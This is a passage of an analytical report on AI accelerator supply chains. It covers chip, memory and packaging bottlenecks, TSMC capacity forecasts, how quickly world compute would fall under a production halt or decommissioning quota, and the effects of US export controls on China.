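- **Packaging:** CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × share of packages that work

The share of working packages appears in all three because a failed package ruins the processor and memory inside it. Typically, 50% to 85% of the dies on an advanced wafer pass their tests. Packaging yields are much higher, at 95% to 99% for the mature version of CoWoS.

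Suppose that in one month there is enough logic for 1,000,000 accelerators, enough packaging for 700,000 and enough HBM for 600,000. Each accelerator needs all three, so output is 600,000. If governments cut logic by 40%, output stays at 600,000, but if they cut HBM by 40%, it falls to 360,000. A production quota therefore reduces output only if the restricted step is, or becomes, the scarcest.

Epoch AI found that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90% of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Phones, PCs and networking equipment used most of the remaining logic.

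A cap on the world's advanced logic output would mostly affect products other than AI chips, because AI companies use only 12% of that output. Suppose governments imposed a cap without controlling who bought the remaining output, and AI companies outbid every other customer for it. To cut accelerator production by 90% from its 2025 level, the cap would have to leave only 1.2% of the world's advanced logic capacity open and close almost 99%. A similar cap on CoWoS would have to close about 91% of capacity, but would do much less damage outside AI. A limit on logic would only be practical if inspectors could tell accelerator wafers from phone wafers and stop only the accelerator wafers.

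### Reconciling Epoch's percentages

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts the four designers' share at "roughly 80–85%" of CoWoS and about 11% of logic. Its detailed methodology puts the shares at 87% and 10% for 2025. The figures differ mainly because they cover different periods.

The four designers' share of CoWoS was 98% in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. As TSMC added capacity, the share fell to 83% in the second quarter, then was 86% in the third and 84% in the fourth. The 80–85% figure refers to those three quarters, while 87% is the average for all of 2025.

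The figure of over 90% is a share of capacity over an earlier period. Chips sold in 2025 were packaged about eight weeks before sale, so Epoch AI compared them with capacity from roughly November 2024 to November 2025. TSMC's capacity in that period was about 580,000 to 625,000 wafers, compared with about 644,000 in calendar 2025. The 87% share corresponds to about 560,000 wafers, which is 93% of the midpoint of the earlier period's range. The two calculations also treat unsold inventory differently, but the change of dates is enough to explain the gap.

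The same shift explains the logic figures. AI used 10 per cent of the 3.8 million advanced wafers that Epoch AI estimates for 2025, or about 380,000, and 12 per cent of the 3.2 to 3.5 million in its earlier window, or about 400,000. Epoch's estimates of how many wafers AI used are therefore close.

None of these percentages measures idle capacity. The 13% of CoWoS capacity that the four designers did not use in 2025 includes production for other designers, lines TSMC was still starting up, and error in the estimates.

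### From packaging to memory to 3 nm logic

Packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's monthly CoWoS capacity then rose from about 39,000 to 66,000 wafers during 2025. Memory became the tightest constraint instead. The designers' share of HBM rose from 64% in the last quarter of 2024 to 85% in the next quarter and 97% by the end of 2025.

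Demand for memory grew quickly because newer chips carry far more of it. An H100 has 80 GB of HBM, while Nvidia's B300, a late version of Blackwell, has 288 GB. Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled in 2025, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while the world market doubled. By the last quarter of that year, memory made up 63% of the four designers' spending on components and packaging 15%, according to Epoch AI.

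In 2026 the shortage spread to logic chips. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newer TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use TSMC's 3 nm process, which had mainly been used for phone and PC chips. In March, Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures are not comparable with Epoch's 12%, because they leave out the 5 nm class, on which Nvidia still made its main chips in 2025, and include the networking chips and ordinary processors that AI servers need. Even so, the change is large enough that a limit on 3 nm wafers would restrict AI far more than it would have in 2025.

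TSMC cannot quickly relieve this shortage because it must build more cleanroom space before it can install more machines. Revenue gives a usable estimate of its 3 nm capacity. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At Epoch AI's middle price of $20,000 a wafer, that is about 400,000 wafers, or 133,000 a month. SemiAnalysis, for which Chiam and colleagues write, estimated 385,000 wafers for the quarter. IDC analyst Zeng (2026) reported that TSMC had raised its 3 nm target to 165,000 wafers a month.

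Analysts disagree about which production step was most constrained in 2026. Chiam and colleagues ranked logic first and memory second, and said packaging constraints were easing. In May, Epoch AI still expected the memory shortage to last through 2027. By September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages of both advanced logic and packaging. According to a SemiWiki forum post summarising an interview, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel argued that EUV machines would be the next limit.

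Their disagreement matters less for a restriction than how close together the limits on logic, memory and packaging now are. When only packaging was scarce, a small cut in logic production would have had little effect on AI. If all three are nearly sold out, a cut in any of them soon reduces the number of accelerators, so governments have more choice about where to apply a restriction.

### Converting wafers into accelerators

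A CoWoS wafer carries several packages, so anyone who knows how many wafers TSMC processed can estimate how many accelerators it packaged. In November 2026 the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES forecast shipments of 26 million high-end accelerators in 2027, with 85.8% of them packaged by TSMC, as DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) states. UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* adds that TSMC's customers would need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers. The calculation is:

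- 26 million × 0.858 = 22.3 million accelerators packaged by TSMC
- 22.3 million ÷ 2.165 million wafers = 10.3 accelerators per wafer

The real number of accelerators per wafer is somewhat higher, because TSMC will also use CoWoS wafers for server processors such as AMD's Venice and Nvidia's Vera. If these processors took a tenth of the wafers, each remaining wafer would hold about 11.4 accelerators.

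Geometry gives a similar answer. Chipmakers measure large packages in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, about 26 by 33 mm. TSMC now makes CoWoS packages of 5.5 reticles, according to UDN's *台積先進封裝跨大步 有利承接更多輝達、超微、博通訂單*. A square of that area is about 69 mm on each side, and ten fit on a 300 mm wafer with a 3 mm margin.

The number of packages per wafer will fall as packages grow. TSMC plans to begin making 14-reticle packages in 2028, each with about ten large processor dies and 20 HBM stacks. Only three squares of that size would fit on a wafer. Each package would be far more powerful, so fewer accelerators per wafer would not mean less compute. Inspectors who counted only packages could badly misjudge how much computing power a factory produces.

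#### Checking the 2025 sales estimate

The sales figures indicate that about 13 million H100e were delivered in 2025. TSMC had capacity for about 644,000 CoWoS wafers that year. If every wafer had carried ten Blackwell chips, at 2.53 H100e each, the total would have been about 16 million H100e. Older chips gave less compute per wafer. Nvidia sold about 3.6 million H100e in its 2025 fiscal year, and JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, which is nearly the same period. At that rate of about 19 H100e per wafer, the 2025 capacity would have produced about 12 million H100e.

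The sales estimate falls between those two results, so it passes the check. The check is useful because the capacity figures come from reports about TSMC's plants, while the sales figures come mostly from the designers' revenue. If the true number of accelerators were double Epoch's estimate, TSMC could not have packaged them all.

Estimates for individual designers also agree fairly well. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, about 3% below JP Morgan's figure. For AMD in 2025, Epoch AI estimates 55,000 wafers and JP Morgan 52,000. The gap is wider for Google's TPUs, where Epoch AI estimates 81,000 and JP Morgan 96,000, but JP Morgan's figure covers all of Broadcom's orders and may include chips for Meta. JP Morgan doesn't publish its method, so outsiders can't tell how independent its figures are.

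Like the sales estimate, the check cannot detect small diversions. Analysts' figures for TSMC's capacity at the end of 2025 range from 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month. A single wafer of Blackwell packages holds about 25 H100e, more than the MIRI draft's threshold of 16. To enforce that threshold, inspectors would have to account for individual wafers inside the plants.

#### Checking the 2027 forecast

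If the 26 million accelerators in the DIGITIMES forecast were on average only as fast as a Blackwell chip, they would add about 66 million H100e in 2027. That is at least as much as the whole stock likely to exist at the end of 2026.

The bottleneck rule can also be used to test whether there would be enough logic. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the 437,000 wafers meant for phone chips in 2026 could instead make about 0.7 million Rubins or 1.5 million TPU v7s. That is about 6 Rubins or 14 TPUs per 3 nm wafer. At IDC's target of 165,000 wafers a month, TSMC would make about 2 million 3 nm wafers a year. If 86% of them went to AI, and none of that share was used for networking chips or server processors, they would be enough for 11 million Rubins or 23 million TPUs.

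Both numbers are below 26 million, so the forecast can be right only if TSMC expands 3 nm production beyond that target or customers make many accelerators on other processes. Both will probably happen to some extent, since TSMC is adding 3 nm capacity and some designs will use 5 nm or 2 nm. But a forecast based on packaging alone could still be too high.

### Why the capacity figures differ

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, but brokers, research firms and equipment suppliers estimate it. Their figures for 2026 range from about 106,000 to 140,000 wafers a month, and most of their figures for 2027 are between 170,000 and 227,000.

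The high figure for 2026 and the low one for 2027 both come from a Taiwanese broker's February report, which UDN covered in *AI 加速器需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預期*. By June the broker had raised its 2027 estimate, according to UDN's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估*. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) reports a range from investors, and Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) reports figures that DIGITIMES gathered from equipment makers.

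| Source | Date in 2026 | 2026 (wafers a month) | 2027 (wafers a month) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDN, from a broker | February | 140,000 | 170,000 | End of year |
| Zeng | March | 125,000 | none | Target, date not stated |
| UDN, from a broker | June | none | 180,000 | End of year |
| TrendForce | June | 120,000–140,000 | none | Level reached during the year |
| Eastmoney | July | over 130,000 | about 200,000 | End of 2026; target for 2027 |
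| Tom's Hardware | October | over 106,000 | 227,000 | Not stated for 2026; target for 2027 |
| UDN, from DIGITIMES | November | none | 180,000 | Average customer demand |

Much of the difference between the 2026 estimates is probably because some are averages for the year and others are year-end levels. If capacity rose steadily from 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 140,000 a year later, it would average 105,000 over the year. That is close to the low figure of 106,000, which Tom's Hardware attributes to industry estimates cited by TrendForce. In the same month, Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs* reported over 130,000 for 2026, which is consistent with the year-end level of 140,000.

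The 227,000 figure for 2027 looks like a year-end level. It is 62% above 140,000, which is consistent with TrendForce's separate forecast that TSMC will expand CoWoS by more than 60% by 2027. If 227,000 were the average for the year, capacity would have to pass 300,000 by December, well above any published forecast. The likely increase in a year is therefore closer to 60%, although capacity would appear to more than double if the pair of figures were treated as the same measure.

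The broker expects TSMC's capacity to reach 180,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027, while DIGITIMES expects customers to need that many on average throughout the year. To meet that demand, TSMC would have to finish 2027 at about 220,000 to 230,000. If capacity instead rises from 140,000 to 180,000 during the year, as the broker expects, TSMC would process about 1.92 million wafers, 11% fewer than DIGITIMES expects customers to need.

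Forecasts still differ after these corrections. Eastmoney also reports that optimistic suppliers expect capacity to reach 240,000 to 260,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027. At the top of that range, TSMC would process over 400,000 more wafers that year than under the broker's forecast. At ten Blackwell-class chips a wafer, the difference is more than 10 million H100e, nearly the total sold in 2025. Reaching that range also depends on equipment arriving on time. Chen (2026) wrote in July, in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, that packaging equipment took at least seven to nine months to deliver and that TSMC had not yet decided which suppliers would get the orders.

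Estimates of capacity outside TSMC are further apart. TrendForce's June report estimates that other packagers will add capacity for 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. DIGITIMES expects the two largest, ASE and Amkor, to handle 466,000 wafers in 2027, 5.5 times as many as in 2026, which implies about 85,000 in 2026, or 7,000 a month. TrendForce's figure measures capacity and DIGITIMES's measures demand, but with TSMC's lines full and customers being turned away, other packagers would be unlikely to leave most of such a large expansion idle. I would not rely on the higher figure without plant-level evidence.

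Forecasts also change quickly. In mid-2025, DIGITIMES expected TSMC to reach 88,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. A year later, its sources expected more than 130,000. A trend baseline drawn from the first forecast would have been about a third too low within 18 months.

### Would production be simple to stop?

The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book calls stopping production "simple" because so few firms control the critical steps. The supply data largely support that premise. Leading accelerators need processors from one dominant company and memory from one of three companies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the chip supply chain as "narrow and amenable to monitoring".

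The bottleneck rule strengthens this case because governments don't need to close every step. If TSMC stopped packaging accelerators in 2027, about 86% of the high-end accelerators in the DIGITIMES forecast would have no packager, leaving 14%, or 3.7 million chips. If TSMC also stopped making accelerator processors, that would affect many of the remaining chips too, since other packagers often use TSMC's dies.

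Taiwan could therefore stop most of the world's production by itself. South Korea could come close by halting its HBM production. In one quarter of 2025, Micron's HBM revenue was nearly $2 billion in a world market of roughly $9.5 billion, so SK Hynix and Samsung probably supplied about four-fifths. Micron's fifth would remain if South Korea halted production, so a 90% cut at the memory step would also need the United States to act.

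The Netherlands has much less immediate power. If it stopped ASML from shipping EUV machines, fabs could not expand as planned, but they could keep printing wafers with the machines they already own. Such an order is therefore better suited to limiting production over several years than to stopping it right away.

US export controls also affect foreign companies. They effectively closed the Chinese HBM market to Samsung, a Korean company, after December 2024. But this is weak evidence that Washington could impose a complete halt, because Samsung lost customers in only one country while American designers were buying almost all the HBM that anyone could make. Under a worldwide halt, there would be no other AI customers to buy the output.

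China cannot order TSMC or SK Hynix to stop production, and its own chipmakers would not have to obey an order from Taipei or Washington. But Chinese chipmakers' output is still comparatively small. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2025 total at 530,000 H100e, which is about 4% of that year's world sales. A 90% cut in production is therefore possible in theory without China's cooperation, though the United States might not accept a halt that left only Chinese factories running.

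An order to halt production would also hurt the economies of the governments that gave it. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are the three most valuable companies in Asia that are not state-owned, according to Epoch AI, and Chiam and colleagues describe AI as by far the main source of TSMC's growth. Taiwan's government is the one best able to stop production alone, but it would lose more than almost anyone else by doing so. This is a reason to expect that a halt would require compensation, pressure or security guarantees from larger powers, even though the order might go to only one company.

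Taiwan's control over accelerator supply may weaken somewhat over time. TecnoAndroid reports that TSMC plans to expand packaging in Arizona and at AP7, bringing total capacity to 260,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028. Once wafers made in Arizona no longer have to cross the Pacific for packaging, Taipei could not halt production of all TSMC accelerators without American consent.

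## How fast would the world's compute fall if production stopped?

If every accelerator plant stopped tomorrow, the world's existing compute would barely shrink for several years, but within a year the total would be far below what it was on course to reach. Both are true because most of the chips are new.

### Falling behind the trend

Sales of compute have grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. When sales grow steadily for long enough, the stock grows at the same rate, so a stock of 330 units today was 100 units a year ago and about 30 the year before that. About 70% of today's stock is less than a year old, and about 91% is less than two years old. The sales count for the end of 2025 gives similar shares, about 65% and just over 90%.

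Suppose governments let makers deliver only enough chips to replace those that fail. The world's stock of compute would stay at 330 units, while the trend baseline would climb to 1,089 after one year and about 3,600 after two. The stock would then be 70% below the trend after one year and 91% below it after two, even though no compute had been lost. If the trend instead grew 2.5-fold a year, the slower rate seen since 2024, the shortfalls would be 60% and 84%, and the stock would take two and a half years to fall 90% below the trend.

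Working compute would rise at first. If installation takes a quarter, as Epoch AI assumes in its main scenario, owners still had about 4 million H100e to install at the end of 2025. If a halt at that point had stopped only the fabs, about 3 million more H100e already in production would still have been finished. Working compute could therefore have grown from 16 million to about 23 million H100e after the halt, minus any failures.

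### Why a young stock lasts so long

How quickly the stock then shrinks depends on how long accelerators last, and there are two simple ways to model that. One assumes that a constant share *f* of the working chips fails each year, whatever their age, so that (1 − *f*)ᵗ of the stock is left after *t* years. The time it takes to halve is then:

**halving time = ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − *f*)**

At 5% a year, the stock takes about 13.5 years to halve. At 9% it takes 7.3 years.

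The other model gives every chip the same life of *L* years, after which it stops. If *g* is the natural logarithm of the past yearly growth factor (ln 3.3, or about 1.19), then:

**share left after *t* years = (1 − e^(−g(L−t))) ÷ (1 − e^(−gL))**

The top line measures the chips young enough to last another *t* years, and the bottom line measures the whole stock. If chips last six years, only those already more than three years old will stop working within three years of a halt in production. They make up less than 3% of the stock, so 97% remains. After five years 70% remains, and all of it stops working during the sixth year.

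The faster the stock of chips was growing before production stopped, the longer most of its compute would last. If the stock had stopped growing long before the halt, its chips would be spread evenly across all ages, so a sixth of them would stop working each year and only half would be left after three years. In a fast-growing stock, the first chips to stop are the few made when the industry was tiny. Half of the present stock is less than seven months old, so if all chips have the same fixed life, the stock would halve only seven months before the last chip stops.

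Real chip lifetimes vary. In an estimate of the installed stock of Nvidia chips, Epoch AI assumes that lifetimes follow a bell curve with an average of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. The table applies that assumption and the simpler ones to a stock that had been growing 3.3-fold a year.

| Lifetime assumption | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years | Half gone after | 90% gone after |
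|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% fail each year | 86% | 77% | 13.5 years | 45 years |
| 9% fail each year | 75% | 62% | 7.3 years | 24 years |
| All last exactly 6 years | 97% | 70% | 5.4 years | 5.9 years |
| Average of 5 years, varying | 77% | 32% | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| All last exactly 3 years | 0% | 0% | 2.4 years | 2.9 years |

Compute falls by a large amount within three years only if chips have a three-year life. The long tails in the first two rows are not very reliable, because they are calculated as if a twenty-year-old chip were no more likely to fail than a new one.

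Epoch's estimates for Nvidia's older chips show that a generation's share of computing power can fall sharply without its chips disappearing. The Volta generation supplied 96% of the computing power of Nvidia's installed data-centre chips at the start of 2020, but only 2% by the end of 2024, because newer chips had added so much more. Even after Epoch's allowance for failures, there was about a quarter more Volta compute in 2024 than in 2020.

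### How often accelerators fail

The most widely quoted failure rate comes from a single training run, in which Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Data Center Dynamics reported that the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the interruptions and their high-bandwidth memory caused 72. Scaled up to a year, those 220 failures give the 9% rate that Tom's Hardware published:

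**220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 = 9.1%**

Tom's Hardware multiplies this by three to get 27% over three years. Compounding gives slightly less, about 25%.

Other estimates from the same run give different rates because they count different failures. Epoch AI's stock estimate counts 268 GPU-related failures, a rate of 11% a year, or one failure per GPU every nine years. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses one failure per 50,000 hours, or about six years. That figure includes all 419 interruptions, some of them from network switches and cables, so it is a poor guide to how long a GPU lasts.

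A bigger problem is that an interruption only means the training job stopped, and the GPU may have worked well after a reset. Records from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, suggest that this is common. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examined 855 days of logs from 848 of Delta's A40 and A100 GPUs. It found 63,253 errors, or about 75 per GPU, yet the average GPU server was available 99.5% of the time. One bad GPU produced 99% of the errors in the largest category.

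Very few of Delta's GPUs had memory faults serious enough to suggest replacement. Six had errors that the chip could not correct, four had run out of spare memory where they needed it, and four had errors that spread beyond the affected program. Even if those were fourteen different GPUs and staff replaced them all, the loss would have been only 0.7% a year. Delta also logged 31 cases in which a GPU dropped off the system's internal connection. If each had meant the loss of one more GPU, the total would have been about 2.3% a year. Other faults could add to that. A commercial data centre that used its GPUs more heavily might also lose more, since Delta's were busy only 40% to 51% of the time.

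Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, provides a longer record. It had 18,688 GPUs and stayed useful for nearly seven years, according to *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020). *SSH-Net* (2026) uses cleaned data on 19,319 of Titan's GPUs. The first failure was a lost connection for 1,127 of them and an uncorrectable memory error for 3,093, while the other 78% had neither. If a typical GPU served about six years, roughly 4% of the GPUs had a first failure each year.

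Epoch cites a much worse figure for Titan, one failure per GPU every 2.9 years. At that rate, only about one GPU in eight would last six years without failing, which is hard to reconcile with 78%. Repeated failures of the same units may explain part of the gap. Epoch treats 2.9 years as a lower bound on lifespan because many failures are not permanent.

Titan also shows why a low failure rate in the early years may not last. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, GPUs began failing in 2016, about four years into the machine's life, because resistors on their boards were corroding. GPUs that ran hotter and did more work failed more often. A similar defect in a popular modern accelerator could remove a large part of the stock at around the same time, and data from a 54-day run would not reveal it.

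The most pessimistic claims are harder to assess. Tom's Hardware reported an unnamed Google architect's view that data-centre GPUs last only one to three years. If Meta's GPUs had an average life of three years and failed at a steady rate, about 800 would have failed permanently during the Llama run, three times the actual number of GPU-related failures of any kind. But the GPUs were fairly new and could have worn out later. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in IBM's AI clusters. If all those failures had been permanent, IBM would have lost between 22% and 46% of its hardware each year, but many led to repairs by the vendor.

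On this evidence, permanent losses of 1% to 5% a year seem likely in a chip's first few years, and 9% is a cautious upper estimate. There is very little data on chips older than about seven years. The records also cover only Nvidia GPUs, so applying these rates to Google's TPUs is a guess.

### Why owners replace working chips

Companies often stop using chips that still work. In their accounts, they estimate how long they will use their machines and spread the cost over those years. A $30,000 accelerator costs $5,000 a year over six years or $10,000 a year over three, so a longer estimate makes current profits look better.

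Tech companies' estimates of how long their servers last have changed a lot. Amazon, Google and Microsoft raised the estimates for their cloud businesses from three or four years in 2017 to six by 2023, according to SiliconANGLE. In 2025, Amazon shortened its estimate for some equipment while Meta lengthened its own, according to the National Law Review. CTech reports that Meta now allows seven years for some servers that don't run AI.

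Michael Burry, an investor who thinks the big cloud companies are overstating their profits, puts the economic life of GPUs at two to three years. He estimates that using shorter lives could reduce the companies' reported earnings by more than $176 billion over several years from 2026. Nvidia replies that its customers depreciate GPUs over four to six years based on how long the hardware has proved useful. SiliconANGLE's analysts also reject the shorter estimate, because chips too slow for training can still be used for inference.

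The two sides are mostly arguing about money, so their figures are a weak guide to what would happen after a halt. Fortune (2026) reports a definition under which hardware is obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, its running costs and the cost of capital. A chip can be obsolete by this definition and still be worth running, because switching it off doesn't recover the purchase price. An H100 uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is roughly $1,000 of electricity a year for a chip that cost about $30,000, so its owner would have reason to keep it running long after it had become a bad investment.

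Owners usually retire working chips because they can buy better ones for the same space and power. Amazon recorded about $920 million in charges at the end of 2024 for retiring servers and network equipment early. In a filing quoted by the newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet, Amazon attributed the decision to faster technological development, particularly in AI. A production halt would remove that motive, since there would be no new accelerators to buy.

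Scarcity would also make old chips more valuable. Epoch assumes that GPU prices normally fall by about 30% a year, but it reported in its May 2026 newsletter that hourly GPU rental prices had risen by around 30% that year as compute ran short. A halt in production would presumably push rents much higher. Many owners would have a reason to switch off working hardware only if demand for AI collapsed or rules barred profitable uses.

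So a halt would delay economic replacement, and the depletion formulas shouldn't treat depreciation periods of three to six years as chip lifespans. Even in normal times, a company may sell a chip it no longer carries in its accounts to another company for use in its data centre. The sale doesn't reduce the stock, but it may make the chip harder to trace.

### Repair without new chips

Repair would slow the decline further. Recent Nvidia GPUs can replace a faulty row of memory with a spare, up to 512 times per GPU. Delta's staff could clear many other errors by resetting the GPU or restarting the server, although removing a server from service and restarting it could take up to 48 hours. Titan's operators had to make more drastic repairs, reworking its GPUs in three rounds, two of them on the mechanical assembly, but the machine still ran for nearly seven years.

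Large clusters need few spare servers while repairs continue. Epoch considers a cluster of a million GPUs in 125,000 servers, with 20 servers failing every hour. If each takes a day to replace, 480 spares are enough, or about 0.4% of the cluster. If production stopped, those spares would run out unless technicians could repair the failed servers and put them back in use.

The rate of decline would depend heavily on whether owners salvaged working GPUs from broken servers. Servers usually hold eight accelerators. At a 9% annual failure rate, 53% of those servers would have at least one dead GPU after a year. Owners who scrapped every such server would lose more than half of their compute, but they would lose only 9% if technicians moved the good GPUs into complete servers. Factories could continue to supply fans, power supplies and network cables under a halt on accelerator production, unless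 the agreement also banned those parts.

A technician can replace a corroded resistor on a board, but a serious fault inside the chip package usually can't be repaired. A production halt that allowed makers to deliver replacement packages would freeze the stock of chips rather than let it shrink, so negotiators would have to decide what counts as a spare part.

### Comparing the restrictions

The next table assumes a trend of 3.3-fold growth a year and, in all rows but one, an annual failure rate of 9%. Times are in years from the start of the restriction. "Growth halved" means that the stock doubles every fourteen months instead of every seven. In the two rows with decommissioning, officials destroy working chips in addition to the losses from failure.

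| Restriction | 50% below trend | 90% below trend | 50% below present | 90% below present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth halved | 1.2 | 3.9 | never | never |
| Production frozen at its present rate | 1.4 | 3.1 | never | never |
| Stock frozen (replacements only) | 0.6 | 1.9 | never | never |
| Production halted | 0.5 | 1.8 | 7.3 | 24 |
| Production halted, with Epoch AI's lifetimes | 0.6 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
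| Halt, and 25% of the remaining stock decommissioned each year | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 6.0 |
| Halt, and 25% of the starting stock decommissioned each year | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3.0 |

Every restriction in the table brings the world's compute to 90% below the trend within four years, but none short of a halt ever reduces it below its present level. If production stayed at its present rate, the stock would more than double within fifteen months and eventually level off at nearly 14 times its present size, when chips failed as fast as new ones were delivered.

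Halving the growth of the stock immediately would require makers to cut deliveries by 46% on the first day, so it reaches the 50% mark sooner than freezing production does. Deliveries would return to their present rate after about a year and then keep rising, which is why the production freeze reaches the 90% mark first.

Measured against the trend, a complete halt reaches the 90% mark only about seven weeks earlier than a stock freeze. A policy meant to slow the growth of AI could therefore let owners replace failed chips and still be almost as effective, and it would probably face less resistance. A full halt is necessary only if the goal is to reduce compute below today's level.

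If the trend were 2.5-fold growth a year, compute would be 90% below it 2.3 years after production stopped, instead of 1.8. At a constant failure rate, the columns that compare compute with its present level wouldn't change.

### Destroying a quarter of the stock each year

A quarter of the stock at the end of 2025 was 5 million H100e. Decommissioning that much in a year would mean removing about 417,000 H100e a month, more than xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre. This would be fewer physical chips if most were recent, because the Hoppers and Blackwells that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025 averaged about 1.7 H100e each. At that ratio, the monthly total would be about 250,000 chips. Older Nvidia chips and Amazon's Trainium2 provide less compute each, so the real total is probably between 250,000 and 420,000 chips a month, or roughly 8,000 to 14,000 a day.

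By the end of 2026 the stock could be 50 to 65 million H100e. The same 25% annual loss would then be 1.0 to 1.4 million H100e a month.

Removing the chips looks physically manageable, since companies were buying about 1.3 million H100e a month in the last quarter of 2025, and unplugging servers is easier than building data centres for them. Paying for the removal would be harder, because owners would expect compensation and the 417,000 H100e would cost about $6 billion a month to replace at the price per unit of compute of a new Blackwell chip. Officials would also have to find the chips, as they would under the monitoring that Scher and colleagues propose.

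The wording of the quota would matter as much as its size. If it required destroying a quarter of the remaining chips each year, the number destroyed would fall every year and a 90% cut would take six years. If it required destroying a quarter of the starting stock each year, the cut would take three. The quota would also have to be set in H100e, because an owner could easily undermine a quota counted in chips by handing in old A100s, each with about an eighth of the compute of a Blackwell.

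Owners would offer their broken chips first. If those counted towards a quota of 25% of the remaining stock, officials would destroy working chips equal to only about 16% of that stock each year, and a 90% cut would take eight years instead of six.

The last part of the cut would be the hardest to verify. A 90 per cent cut from the level at the end of 2025 would leave about 2 million H100e. If around a million H100e remained untraced, as Koopmanschap and Barten roughly estimate, hidden chips could make up half of the compute the target allowed.

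## What happened when chip supply was cut before?

Nobody has stopped the world's production of accelerators, so forecasts of what a halt would do must rely on smaller interruptions. Since 2020, the United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips out of China, memory makers have cut output to raise prices, accidents have shut factories, and demand has twice exceeded supply. The American export controls are the most useful case because they target accelerators and have lasted four years.

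### The export-control rules

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips. The rules also covered equipment for making advanced chips, as CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023) explains. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which matched the arithmetic speed of its A100 and H100 but had slower links. According to Epoch AI, the A800 began shipping that month.

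BIS closed this route on 17 October 2023. It replaced the link-speed limit with a limit on performance density, which is computing power relative to chip area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). BIS also extended its licence requirements to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips through intermediaries. Nvidia then designed the much slower H20 and began shipping it in February 2024. In April 2025, BIS also required a licence for the H20.

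*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology, uses Epoch's data to estimate what Chinese customers bought legally in each period. The monthly rates in the table are the analysis's totals divided by the number of months in each period.

| Period | Nvidia chips on legal sale | Chips sold to China | H100e | H100e a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
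| June 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 | about 2,200 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 and H800 | 237,000 | 155,000 | about 13,000 |
| February 2024 to April 2025 | H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | about 15,000 |

The A100 figure is the least reliable because Epoch's Nvidia data start in 2022, so the count may leave out earlier sales. If Nvidia sold all 198,000 chips in the first nine months of 2022, the monthly rate was closer to 7,000 H100e. Even so, China's legal supply of compute rose after the first rule and slightly again after the second.

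Under the controls, the amount of compute China legally received from Nvidia each month did not fall, but its share of Nvidia's compute fell by about three-quarters. Nvidia's sales to everyone else were growing much faster. While the A800 and H800 were on sale, they accounted for about 20% of Nvidia's AI chip revenue and probably a similar share of the compute it sold, since they cost about as much as the chips they replaced. The H20 later accounted for about 13% of revenue but only 4% to 5% of the compute.

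The second rule also made compute more expensive. An H800 cost $25,000 to $35,000 and counts as one H100e. An H20 cost about $12,000, but it takes nearly seven of them to make one H100e, so Chinese buyers paid roughly $80,000 for the same arithmetic speed. (H100e understates what they got, because the H20 has a lot of fast memory. ChinaTalk thinks it is arguably better than an H100 for running finished models.)

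### How quickly legal sales recovered

Legal supply recovered almost immediately after the first rule and within about four months of the second, once Nvidia had released the H20. The analyst Claus Aasholm, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs sell surprisingly well in China*, calculated that H20 sales were then growing by 50% a quarter.

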